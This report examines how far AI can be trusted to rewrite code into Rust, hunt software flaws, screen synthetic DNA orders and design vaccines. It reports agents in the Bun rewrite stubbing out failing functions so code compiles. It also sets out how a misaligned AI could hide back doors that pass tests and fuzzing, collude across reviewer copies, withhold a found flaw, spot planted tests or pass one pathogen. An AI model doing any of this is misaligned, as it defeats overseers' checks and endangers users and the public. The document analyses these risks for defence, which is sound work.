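*The Great Refactor* (2025), by the American think tank IFP, proposes using AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. It cites estimates that memory errors cause around 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Translating code into safe Rust removes this whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found, whereas a patch removes only one. A new non-profit would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation.

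DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, already has a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). It funds research into tools that use both AI and older methods to translate C automatically without changing what the program does. The Great Refactor would apply the best available tools to important libraries and persuade people to adopt the results.

IFP wants automated checks that go beyond ordinary tests, followed by review from security and Rust experts. It concedes that even extensive tests may not show that a translation matches the original. It also expects attackers to turn to other weaknesses as memory errors disappear.

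It also predicts that human review will be the bottleneck. For illustration, if the organisation employed 50 reviewers for five years and each worked 220 days a year, each would have to read about 1,800 lines every working day to cover 100 million lines. The organisation would probably have to rely on automated checks for much of the code.

### Tests the AI has seen and tests it has not

A study of six interpreters shows most clearly how much those checks miss. Interpreters run code written in another language, so they often handle input from strangers. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Reboot to translate the interpreters, which ranged from 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Its AI agents first strip features from the C program until only a minimal version remains, which for a JavaScript interpreter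 could do little more than print "hello". The agents translate this version into Rust and then restore the features step by step, testing the whole program at each stage.

All six translations passed every test supplied to the system, and between 62 and 92 per cent of the tests it had never seen. The agents kept working until the supplied tests passed, so a perfect score on those shows little more than that they had finished. A failure on an unseen test may not be a security flaw, but it means the program does not behave as its users expect. Owners who want to estimate c, the share of faults their tests catch, should withhold some tests from the AI.

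The compiler's guarantees were more reliable. Wang and colleagues reintroduced 20 old vulnerabilities into one interpreter before translating it to Rust, and the memory-related ones were gone from the Rust version. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780 and needed one to eleven short human interventions. The cost was at most about 30 cents per line, well below the dollar per line in the Great Refactor's budget, but the 30 cents excludes any expert review.

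### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how AI agents translated it into Rust from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which owns it, and used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Between 3 and 14 May 2026, up to 64 copies of the model at a time translated about 535,000 lines. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

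For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught some serious bugs. In one case, the compiler had accepted new code that set a C library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

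The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. They stopped after he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it.

Sumner merged the translation once it passed Bun's entire test suite, which on Linux had about 60,000 tests and made 1.4 million checks. He read much of the code himself, but the change was a million lines long, far more than one person can read carefully in 11 days. By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, or things the translation had broken.

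Most of these came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that added a file to a list sat inside an assertion, a statement that checks a programmer's assumption. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust runs it only in the debug version, which developers use for testing. The feature therefore worked in debug builds but broke in the version that users receive.

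Another regression shows the value of Rust's guarantees. The agents had left in a placeholder that sharply lowered the number of file names Bun could store. Large projects hit the limit and triggered an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust halted the program before it could write past the end of a list.

Bun gets only part of that protection because it contains so much unsafe code. An AI-generated audit, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), counted 13,365 unsafe blocks on 21 May and estimated that about 9,300 could be removed. It also found functions marked as safe that could cause memory errors. A user had publicly reported one such function a few days earlier, according to a summary in abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). In July, Sumner said that about 4 per cent of the code was inside unsafe blocks.

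Anthropic began shipping the translation inside its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026) inspected the tool in July and concluded that the Rust code was running on millions of devices. The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed on 20 August.

The next version, 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues, more than a dozen of which were regressions in 1.4.0, according to Bun's release notes. One regression made some network requests time out early. The regressions may not all have come from the translation, since 1.4.0 also added many features. Version 1.4.1 also fixed a case in which Bun could free memory that was still in use, and changed an insecure default in how Bun verified a website's identity. Safe Rust does not prevent mistakes like that insecure default. Version 1.4.2 then fixed a regression introduced in 1.4.1, according to its release notes.

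Gergely cautions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a rewrite like Bun's needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The Great Refactor would select for good tests, but many of the neglected libraries it is meant to help are unlikely to have such an engineer available.

### Faults designed to pass the tests

Nothing suggests that any of Bun's regressions was deliberate, but a hostile author could imitate them. An AI that wanted to disable a security check could put it inside a Rust debug assertion, so that it ran in the debug version but not in the released one. Anyone who found the fault would probably take it for a translation mistake, fix it and let the agents continue.

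Unlike most honest errors, a back door can be made to respond to a single input. Suppose it opens only when the input contains a particular eight-byte value, one of about 18 billion billion possibilities. Since the translation, Bun's team has run its parsers on automatically generated inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. That many random guesses would have about a one in 180 million chance of finding the back door. Tools that generate such inputs do better than random guessing because they track which parts of the program each input reaches. But the back door's author can remove that advantage by storing only a scrambled form of the value, so that the tool can't measure whether its guesses are getting closer.

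Neither tests nor review caught the back door discovered in 2024 in xz, a compression program found on most Linux systems. A contributor made useful changes for about two years, became one of the project's maintainers, and then hid harmful code in files that looked like test data. An extra step in the published release packages added this code to the finished program. The program still compressed files correctly, so the tests passed. An engineer at another organisation found the back door only because he investigated why remote logins had become slightly slower.

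An AI that translates libraries would start with the kind of trust that this contributor took two years to earn, and would have it in many projects at once. But the owners still have the old program, so they can run both versions on the same inputs and question any new code that has no counterpart in the original. They can also build each release themselves from the reviewed source, which would have kept out the extra step in xz.

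### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

Since people can't read all the code, owners will want AI to review it too. Bun's experience suggests that AI review catches many unintentional errors, even when the author and the reviewer are copies of the same model. Giving the reviewer only the change prevents it from adopting the author's reasoning, but doesn't remove misconceptions that both copies learned in training.

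Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer misses 10 faults in every 100. If a second reviewer has the same miss rate and its misses are independent, the two together miss only one, and c rises from 0.90 to 0.99. But if both run on the same model, and no copy of that model can recognise eight of the ten faults, the pair still misses slightly more than eight, and c rises only to about 0.92. Adding a hundred more copies would not bring the misses below eight.

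Deliberate faults are worse. If the model has wrong aims, the reviewing copy may recognise a back door that another copy wrote and approve it. The copies need not communicate, because each can work out what another would have done. If the owner relied on their agreement, c would then be close to zero for the faults that matter most.

A reviewer model from a different developer is therefore more useful than another copy of the same model. Using one may also reduce quality very little. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial in which departments used AI to look for flaws in their public code. It reports that many leading models scan code about equally well if people design the task properly. Models from different developers may still miss some of the same flaws, since they learn from much of the same public code. One team in the trial used six AI stages that each challenged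 the one before, and still had a person check every line of the result.

Code review also exposes an AI to hijacking, because bug reports and proposed changes come from strangers. The trial found a flaw in one government repository's automation that let outsiders run their own commands by posting a specially written comment on a proposed change. An attacker might have been able to use this to steal passwords or tamper with the approval of changes. An AI reviewer that takes instructions from such comments would create a similar vulnerability.

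### More flaws than people can handle

In the early trial of Mythos Preview, fixing flaws lagged far behind finding them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The figures below are as of 22 May 2026, only weeks into the project. They cover flaws that the model rated high or critical, except that the last two rows use a person's rating where one was available.

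| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model flagged | 6,202 |
| People checked | 1,752 |
| Proved to be real | 1,587 (90.6 per cent of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4 per cent of those checked) |
| Anthropic disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched | 75 |

The model's reports were fairly reliable, so false alarms do not explain why so few flaws had been patched. Anthropic notes that many disclosures were recent and that it may have missed some patches. But it also found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

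Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic reports that customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In the UK trial, nine government organisations spent £13,000 on AI use over a month and produced 407 findings, some of which they already knew about. They fixed all the critical ones. Even so, the UK Government concludes that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because people still have to validate and prioritise each finding and review the patch.

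Owners with a long queue will be tempted to let AI do the review as well. This may be reasonable for a small patch for a known flaw, where a test can show that the attack no longer works and a person can read the few lines that changed. It is riskier for a rewrite, which gives the AI far more places to hide a fault and a reviewer far more to read.

### Finding flaws takes more trust than fixing known ones

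A list of unpatched flaws is a hazardous by-product because an attacker could use it to break into systems. On 22 May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet disclosed to maintainers, and another 455 that it had disclosed but had not seen patched. It does not publish the details until patches are widely in use. Mythos Preview also built a working attack for one flaw, in a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The attack could have let a criminal's fake website pass for a real bank's. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

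An AI that fixes a known flaw starts from information people already have, but one that looks for new flaws will often be the first to know of them and can do harm by leaving one out of its report. Suppose it finds 100 flaws, reports 99 and keeps the most useful one for itself or for a hijacker. People can confirm that all 99 are real and still have no sign that one is missing, because the usual checks measure false alarms rather than omissions.

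Owners can plant flaws and see whether the AI reports them, but a capable system might recognise the planted ones and report only flaws it thinks people know about. Scanning the same code with another developer's model is a better test, though it would miss any flaw that only the AI being tested can find. Owners should also run the search without network access, so that the AI can't pass its findings to anyone outside.

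The objection that attackers will find the flaws anyway is a strong argument for searching, but it doesn't justify searching faster than people can patch. Anthropic warned in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would soon be widely available, and by July Fable 5, which Sumner places in the same class, was generally available. The more easily attackers can find a flaw themselves, the less harm a leaked list of flaws adds and the more dangerous it is to leave the flaw unfound. But if owners can fix 50 flaws a month, an AI that finds 500 a month mostly adds to a list that somebody might steal.

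### Job profile

The profile assumes that the AI can't change the tests, that some tests are hidden from it, that someone else reviews any unsafe code, and that people decide what to release. Under these conditions, patching a known flaw requires moderate alignment, more than writing code with a proof does. A large rewrite requires more than a patch because people can read less of it, and finding new flaws requires the most of the three. If the AI installs its own patches on live systems, it needs considerably more alignment.

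| Factor | Patching and rewriting | Finding new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Checking before use | Good for memory errors in safe Rust and for small patches. Weak for deliberate faults in large rewrites. | Good for showing that a reported flaw is real. Very weak for showing that the report is complete. |
| Size and reversibility of harm | Potentially large, because one library may run on millions of devices. Owners can restore the old code but cannot undo a theft. | Large if the list leaks before patches are in use. Nobody can make an attacker forget a flaw. |
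| Access | Moderate. The AI needs the source code and a test machine, but no live systems. | Moderate. It needs the source code and somewhere to test attacks, without a network connection. |
| Time for review | Ample for rewrites. Short for patches to flaws that attackers already know about. | Usually enough to verify a report, but the risk of a leak grows with the delay before a patch. |
| Hostile input | Moderate, since bug reports and outside contributions may contain hidden instructions. | Moderate, since strangers may have written some of the code under examination. |
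| Hazardous by-products | Some. A published patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. | Severe. The main product is a list of openings, sometimes with working attacks. |

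## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI that screens DNA orders can do harm by letting one dangerous order through, much as an AI that searches software for flaws can do harm by leaving one out of its report. Software owners can patch a flaw once they learn of it, but a company can't take back DNA that a customer has already copied. How much alignment the work requires depends on whether the AI improves the screening software, flags orders for a person to examine, or clears orders on its own.

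### How a company screens an order

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA sends its sequence, the string of letters that describes the molecule, to a company that makes and ships the DNA. A careful company first runs software that compares the order with sequences of concern, which come from dangerous pathogens or encode toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the usual rule, under which the software flags an order if its best match in a large database is a sequence of concern. Otherwise, the company can clear the order.

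Staff then follow up the flagged orders. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. A flag only prompts these checks, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

Companies can write their own screening software or use someone else's. The Common Mechanism is an open-source tool from IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation. SecureDNA uses cryptography to screen orders without exposing customers' designs. Both check whether an order resembles known threats.

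### The law in late 2026

Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system", but the United States has begun to change that. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy for everyone who receives federal money for life-science research. They must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, these suppliers must:

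- screen orders with a tool that NIST, the US standards institute, has verified
- check who their customers are
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

Recipients that violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as saying that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not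 get the funds.

The United Kingdom has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. Under it, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The European Union has no binding rule yet, but its proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory for every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

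More than 700 suppliers are known worldwide. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without announcing it. Better screening tools don't help at companies that don't use them, so getting more companies to adopt today's tools may prevent more harm than giving AI a larger role at those that already screen.

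### What the tools missed, before and after an update

Screening by resemblance could miss a protein that AI has designed to work like a known toxin without looking much like it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this on computers in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used freely available AI design software to produce variants of dangerous proteins and submitted them to four screening tools. Some tools could not detect the variants reliably, and thousands of variants got through, according to Microsoft's page on the study.

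The developers then updated the tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports an average detection rate of 97 per cent after the updates, but only for the variants that were more likely, by computer measures, to work like the natural protein.

The remaining 3 per cent is hard to interpret. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they could not say how many of the missed variants would have worked. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later tested harmless stand-in proteins in the laboratory (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, 2025). Their results suggest that the design software may not yet be good enough to get a working protein past the updated tools, which would make the real gap smaller than 3 per cent. But 3 per cent is also an average over the variants the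 first researchers happened to generate, and an attacker would look for the ones that get through.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test, in which the tools had less of each sequence to examine at a time. The test used 5,505 dangerous sequences, mostly AI-designed variants, and 1,036 harmless ones. Two of the four updated tools performed adequately without further changes. The third missed many dangerous sequences and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but other versions of both did better.

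The test left out any variant that fewer than three of the four tools had flagged in the original study. The results are therefore reassuring about variants the tools could already recognise, but have little bearing on those that several tools missed. All four tools also flagged fewer sequences as resemblance to known threats fell. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that better design software could make such tools ineffective, and that the field needs tools that predict what a sequence does, though they know of none ready for use. The start-up Radical Numerics claims that its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

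Screening tools do better on more ordinary sequences. NIST sent the developers of several tools a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and classified more than 97 per cent of the whole set correctly, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*.

### Improving the screening software

An AI can improve screening software without seeing live orders. It might write a better comparison method or fill gaps in the database, and people can then test the new version on sequences known to be dangerous or harmless. However, a misaligned AI could still design the software to pass these tests but not flag a particular pathogen, much as it could hide a back door in a code library it translated.

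Unlike most software owners, screening companies can run the old version of their screening software alongside the new one and hold any order that either version flags. The new version can add flags but never remove one. If it also runs without network access, a hostile author can do little more than fail to improve detection or overwhelm staff with false alarms.

The protection ends when a company retires the old version, which it will want to do if the new one raises fewer false alarms. Before retiring it, the company could run both versions on several years of past orders and have people examine every order that only the old version flagged. This would reveal a gap in the new version's coverage of a pathogen whose DNA legitimate laboratories often order, but probably not of one whose DNA nobody has ordered yet.

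The work also produces information that would help an attacker, because an AI has to learn where a tool's gaps are to close them. For this reason, Wittmann and colleagues did not publish the detailed data from their 2026 study, and other researchers have to request it through IBBIS. An AI that generates the test variants itself would also need some ability to design biological molecules, which is a separate hazard.

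### Flagging orders for a person

Suppose a company receives a million orders, of which ten are dangerous. Its screener catches 97 per cent of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The 97 per cent comes from the test above. The other figures are invented, since nobody knows how many dangerous orders there are.

| | Dangerous orders | Harmless orders |
|---|---|---|
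| Received | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.7 | about 10,000 |
| Cleared | 0.3 | about 990,000 |

The staff would receive about 10,000 flags, of which about ten would be real. If each flag took half an hour, they would need about 5,000 hours, or roughly three people working full time for a year. A company with a million orders could probably afford that. Keeping the reviewers alert would be harder, because they would see about a thousand harmless orders for every dangerous one.

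Better detection would hardly change the workload. A screener that caught all ten dangerous orders would still produce about 10,000 flags. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the flags to about 1,000, of which one in a hundred would be real. An AI could help most by reducing false alarms, for example by recognising harmless genes that come from a dangerous organism, which *Beyond sequence similarity* lists among the causes of needless flags.

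Whenever an AI removes a false alarm, it clears an order. An AI that "only flags" orders also decides which 990,000 orders no person will examine. If it replaces the ordinary software, it therefore needs to be almost as well aligned as an AI that clears orders openly. If it works alongside the software and can only add flags, it needs little alignment. It could then delay legitimate research by flagging too many orders, but customers would complain and the company could switch it off.

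An AI could also summarize each flagged order to save the staff time. A tired reviewer may approve an order because the summary is reassuring, so the AI would have more influence than it seems to. Reviewers should look at the match and the customer's details themselves, and decide before they read the AI's opinion.

### Clearing orders alone

Most orders already ship without a person examining the sequence, because ordinary software has not flagged them. Letting an AI clear orders might therefore remove little human review, and the AI might do better than bored reviewers, but it could also introduce a new risk. Ordinary software has gaps, but it makes the same comparison for every customer and has no aims that could lead it to favor one. An AI with wrong aims could stop every dangerous order except one that served those aims.

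Such an AI would look excellent on average. Suppose it stops every dangerous order except those for one pathogen from one customer. On a test with 10,000 dangerous orders, it would score 100 per cent unless the testers happened to include that combination. An honest screener with a 3 per cent miss rate would miss about 300, so a company that chose by test scores would choose the saboteur. ChinaTalk makes a related point about attackers, noting that a system can work well 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one capable person finds the gap.

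A hijacker could produce the same result with a well-meaning AI. To judge whether an order is legitimate, the AI has to read what the customer says about the research, and perhaps the customer's website and emails. Any of these could contain hidden instructions, which software that only compares sequences would never read. Customers can also lie to an honest AI about their purpose, as they can to human staff, and there is no quick way to check whether the AI judged them correctly.

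A laboratory whose order is wrongly held loses some days and can appeal, but the damage from wrongly shipping a dangerous sequence may be impossible to undo. This favours letting the AI hold orders but requiring a person to release them. Making and shipping DNA usually takes days, so there is seldom an emergency that would justify skipping the person's review.

Cost is the better argument for delegating to the AI. Gammack writes that screening is expensive and that companies that skip it may win customers from those that don't. A company could reduce the cost by letting the AI release flagged orders in a few narrow cases that ordinary records can confirm, such as when an approved laboratory reorders a sequence that a person has already cleared for that laboratory.

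### Blind test orders and a second screener

A company can estimate how often a screener misses dangerous orders by sending it blind test orders. Someone outside the screening team uses a believable customer name to order a sequence that should be flagged, and a few managers make sure that nothing dangerous is shipped. The test orders have to arrive the same way as real ones, because an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. In NIST's comparison, the developers did not know which sequences were dangerous, but they knew they were being tested.

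Under the new US policy, NIST will test both screening tools and suppliers by acting as an attacker would. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* argues for such tests partly because existing lists focus on known threats. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that 90 per cent of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. They also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, so the detailed test results would have to stay secret.

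Blind tests are good at exposing carelessness. If a screener misses 3 per cent of dangerous orders, 100 dangerous test orders have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one miss. If it misses one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Both figures assume that the misses are random. An AI that lets dangerous orders through only when they come from one particular customer will pass every test placed under other names.

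A second screener can catch a dangerous order that the first one misses, even if nobody can predict which order that will be. The company ships an order only if both screeners clear it. If each misses 3 per cent of dangerous orders and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.09 per cent of them. In the example, the expected number of dangerous orders that get through falls from 0.3 to 0.009 per million. False alarms increase, and if those are independent too, the number of flags rises from 10,000 to nearly 20,000.

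The misses may overlap, though, as they can when two AI reviewers check the same code. If two in every 100 dangerous sequences look so unfamiliar that both screeners miss them, at least 2 per cent get through, over 20 times as many as the multiplication predicts. In NIST's test, most disagreements came from a single tool, so a second tool should help a good deal on familiar sequences. But all four tools that Wittmann and colleagues tested on AI-designed variants became weaker as resemblance fell, so their misses probably overlap.

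The best protection against an AI deliberately missing dangerous orders is to pair it with a screener it can't influence. A second copy of the same model may share its blind spots and its aims. Ordinary sequence-comparison software has no aims of its own, but it could serve the model's aims if the model wrote it. A company that lets a model improve its screening software should therefore not also let that model clear orders.

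Suppliers that keep records of orders for eight years can screen those orders again whenever the tools improve, and may find one that an AI should have stopped. By then the customer has the DNA, but the authorities can still investigate, and the supplier can stop using the AI.

### Job profile

The profile assumes that a company keeps its old software running beside any AI-improved version, and that a flagging AI can add flags but not remove them. Under these conditions, flagging orders requires little alignment and improving the software requires a moderate amount. Clearing orders without a second screener requires a great deal. Adding a second screener lowers that requirement only to the extent that its misses are independent of the first's.

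| Factor | Improving the software | Flagging orders for a person | Clearing orders alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking before use | Good on known sequences. Weak for a gap left on purpose. | Good. A person examines each flag, and ordinary software still screens every order. | Poor. Blind tests reveal frequent misses but not rare, chosen ones. |
| Size and reversibility of harm | Very large if many companies replace their old software with a weakened version. | Small. Most errors cause delays that the company can put right. | Possibly catastrophic. Nobody can recall DNA that a customer has copied. |
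| Access | Moderate. The AI needs the code and the database, but no live orders. | Moderate. It reads confidential orders and can hold them. | Large. It can release orders. |
| Time for review | Ample. | Usually days, though reviewers' hours are limited. | Usually days, so a person could decide instead. |
| Hostile input | Low, if people choose the test material. | Moderate. Customers write part of what it reads, but can't use it to remove a flag. | High. A customer's hidden instructions could get an order shipped. |
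| Hazardous by-products | Severe. The AI learns what the tools miss. | Some. It learns what raises a flag. | Serious. It learns which dangerous orders would get through. |

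## Designing vaccines

An AI that only proposes vaccine candidates needs little alignment, as long as the tests stay independent of it and nobody cuts them short. A candidate normally has to pass years of tests, run largely by people who did not design it, before the public receives it. A DNA company has no such safeguard after it ships a dangerous order, because it can't take the order back.

### From candidate to approved vaccine

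A vaccine shows the immune system an antigen, usually a harmless piece or version of a pathogen, so that the body recognises the real pathogen later. The designer chooses the antigen and how to deliver it. Other people then put the candidate through these stages:

| Stage | What people do | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Make the molecule and measure its stability and binding | Designs that work only on a computer | Effects on a whole body |
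| Animal studies | Vaccinate animals and sometimes expose them to the pathogen | Poisonous ingredients, weak immune responses | Reactions that only humans have |
| Phase 1 trial | Give rising doses to a few dozen people | Common, early side effects | Whether the vaccine prevents disease |
| Phase 2 trial | Vaccinate several hundred people | Wrong doses, weak immune responses in humans | Rare side effects |
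| Phase 3 trial | Compare thousands of vaccinated and unvaccinated people | Failure to prevent disease, less common side effects | Very rare or late harm, and harm to a group that nobody analyses separately |
| Manufacturing control | Inspect factories and test samples from each batch | Contamination, wrong strength | Faults absent from the samples |
| Surveillance after approval | Collect doctors' reports and compare health records | Rare side effects | Anything that has not yet harmed someone |

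These stages are a strong check because they measure what a candidate vaccine does, whatever its designer intended. The trials also expose few people at first, with fewer than 100 participants in a typical phase 1 trial, according to Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 harmful candidates enter the process. Laboratory and animal tests stop 800, the first two trial phases stop 160 of the remaining 200, and phase 3 stops 36 of the last 40. Four get through, so c, the share of harmful candidates caught, is 0.996.

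The share would be lower for deliberate faults, but they are also harder to place in a vaccine than in software. Someone who writes a back door can test it on a private copy of the program, whereas an AI can't run a private clinical trial. To plan a harm that appears only after phase 3, it would have to predict human biology far better than anyone can today. This is reassuring about current systems, but less so about much more capable ones.

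### The Virtual Lab's nanobodies

In July 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University described in *Nature* a team of AI agents called the Virtual Lab. They asked it for molecules that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents chose to work on nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies. A nanobody binds to the virus directly, so it is closer to a treatment than a vaccine, although Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) presents this as vaccine research.

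A human gave the problem to an agent acting as head of the laboratory, and that agent created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Another agent acted as a critic and looked for errors. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents started from four known nanobodies and considered possible mutations. One program estimated whether each mutation was biologically plausible, a second predicted how the altered nanobody would fit against the virus, and a third estimated how tightly it would bind. The agents combined these scores and chose 92 candidates.

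The design work took a few days. People contributed about 1 per cent of the content and did all the laboratory work. Bacteria could produce more than 90 per cent of the candidates as soluble proteins, but only two gained the binding the researchers wanted. One bound to the recent variants JN.1 and KP.3, and the other only to JN.1.

Testing the other 90 candidates took some laboratory time and harmed nobody. An AI that is usually wrong can therefore be useful for this job, but not for clearing DNA orders. The two successes were a long way from being medicines. Kim and colleagues note that researchers still had to find out whether these candidates neutralise the virus, how they behave in the body and whether they are safe.

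### AI-designed vaccines in human trials

In June 2026, the University of Cambridge announced results from what it calls the first human trial of a vaccine whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. The vaccine, pEVAC-PS, targets sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19. Its designers applied machine learning to the genetic sequences of known sarbecoviruses to produce an antigen with features common to the group.

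The trial gave the vaccine to 39 healthy adults. It was not randomised, and the participants knew what they were receiving, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*. The researchers saw no serious side effects. The university's claim that this proves the safety of a new way of designing vaccines is too strong, because a side effect that affects one person in a hundred would have about a two in three chance of not appearing among 39 people.

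The evidence that the vaccine works is weak so far. The published study, quoted in Geo News' *In a first, 'universal vaccine' designed by AI* (2026), found that the data do "not support a robust vaccine-induced increase in antibody responses beyond pre-existing levels". The vaccine's own effect is hard to isolate because all the participants had already received two or three doses of a COVID-19 vaccine and, according to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, were recruited during waves of Omicron infections. A larger phase 2 trial is due to follow.

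Another sarbecovirus vaccine, GBP511, entered a combined phase 1 and 2 trial in Australia in January 2026. The Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) describes it as a computer-designed protein particle that carries pieces of four coronaviruses: two from the virus that causes COVID-19, one from the original SARS virus and one from a bat virus. In animals, it protected against related viruses whose pieces it did not carry. The trial will compare it with Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in about 368 adults, with results expected by 2028. Regulators already have experience with computer-designed particles, having approved SKYCovione, an earlier vaccine from the same laboratories, in 2022.

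A cancer treatment called intismeran is further along in clinical testing than either sarbecovirus vaccine. Its makers, Merck and Moderna, design a different version for each patient, with up to 34 targets taken from the patient's tumour. In August 2026, they announced that adding it to a standard drug had reduced recurrence of melanoma in a phase 3 trial of 1,137 patients, according to AJMC (2026). Consultant360 reports that this was an interim analysis and that the companies did not say how large the effect was.

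A trial of an ordinary vaccine tests the same product that the public will receive. With a personalized treatment like intismeran, each patient receives a new version, so a trial can show only that the design method works on average. If an AI chose the targets, it could choose badly for one patient without affecting that average, so it would need to be better aligned than an AI that designs one vaccine for everybody.

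AI has so far shortened the design stage and little else. The pEVAC-PS trial began in late 2021, and its results came out in 2026. Factories still need weeks to make a batch, volunteers need time to develop an immune response, and a phase 3 trial has to run until enough unvaccinated people fall ill.

### Two vaccines that passed their trials

In April 1955, the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine after a trial involving 1.8 million children. The vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde, but one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, failed to kill all the virus in some batches. By the usual estimates, these batches caused about 40,000 mostly mild cases of polio, left around 200 people with some paralysis and killed 10. Doctors noticed that the paralysis often began in the injected limb, and Cutter withdrew its vaccine about two weeks after licensing.

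Salk's design for the polio vaccine was sound. During the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory each tested the vaccine, but after licensing the government relied largely on the manufacturers' records. Cutter's safety tests used samples too small to detect surviving virus reliably.

A vaccine trial tests a design and the batches made for that trial, but not the batches a factory makes afterwards. Unlike an AI that only proposes designs, an AI that controls the factory can exploit this gap, so the owner would need independent tests of every batch.

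Regulators first approved Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine from the French company Sanofi, in December 2015, after phase 3 trials with more than 30,000 children. The Philippines then gave it to over 800,000 schoolchildren. In November 2017, Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make later dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination.

There are four types of dengue virus, and a second infection is often worse than the first. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act like a first infection, so the child's first real infection behaves like a second. Over five years, about 3.1 per cent of vaccinated children in this group went to hospital with dengue, against 1.9 per cent of unvaccinated ones. Among children who had already had dengue, vaccination cut the figure from about 2.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

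The vaccine therefore looked good on average. The trials had taken blood before vaccination from only a minority of the children, so researchers could not properly separate those who had already had dengue from those who had not until they found a way to do it with later samples. In the third year, more of the youngest vaccinated children went to hospital, which was a warning sign. Regulators responded by restricting the vaccine mainly to children aged nine and over, but age was a poor guide to who had already had dengue.

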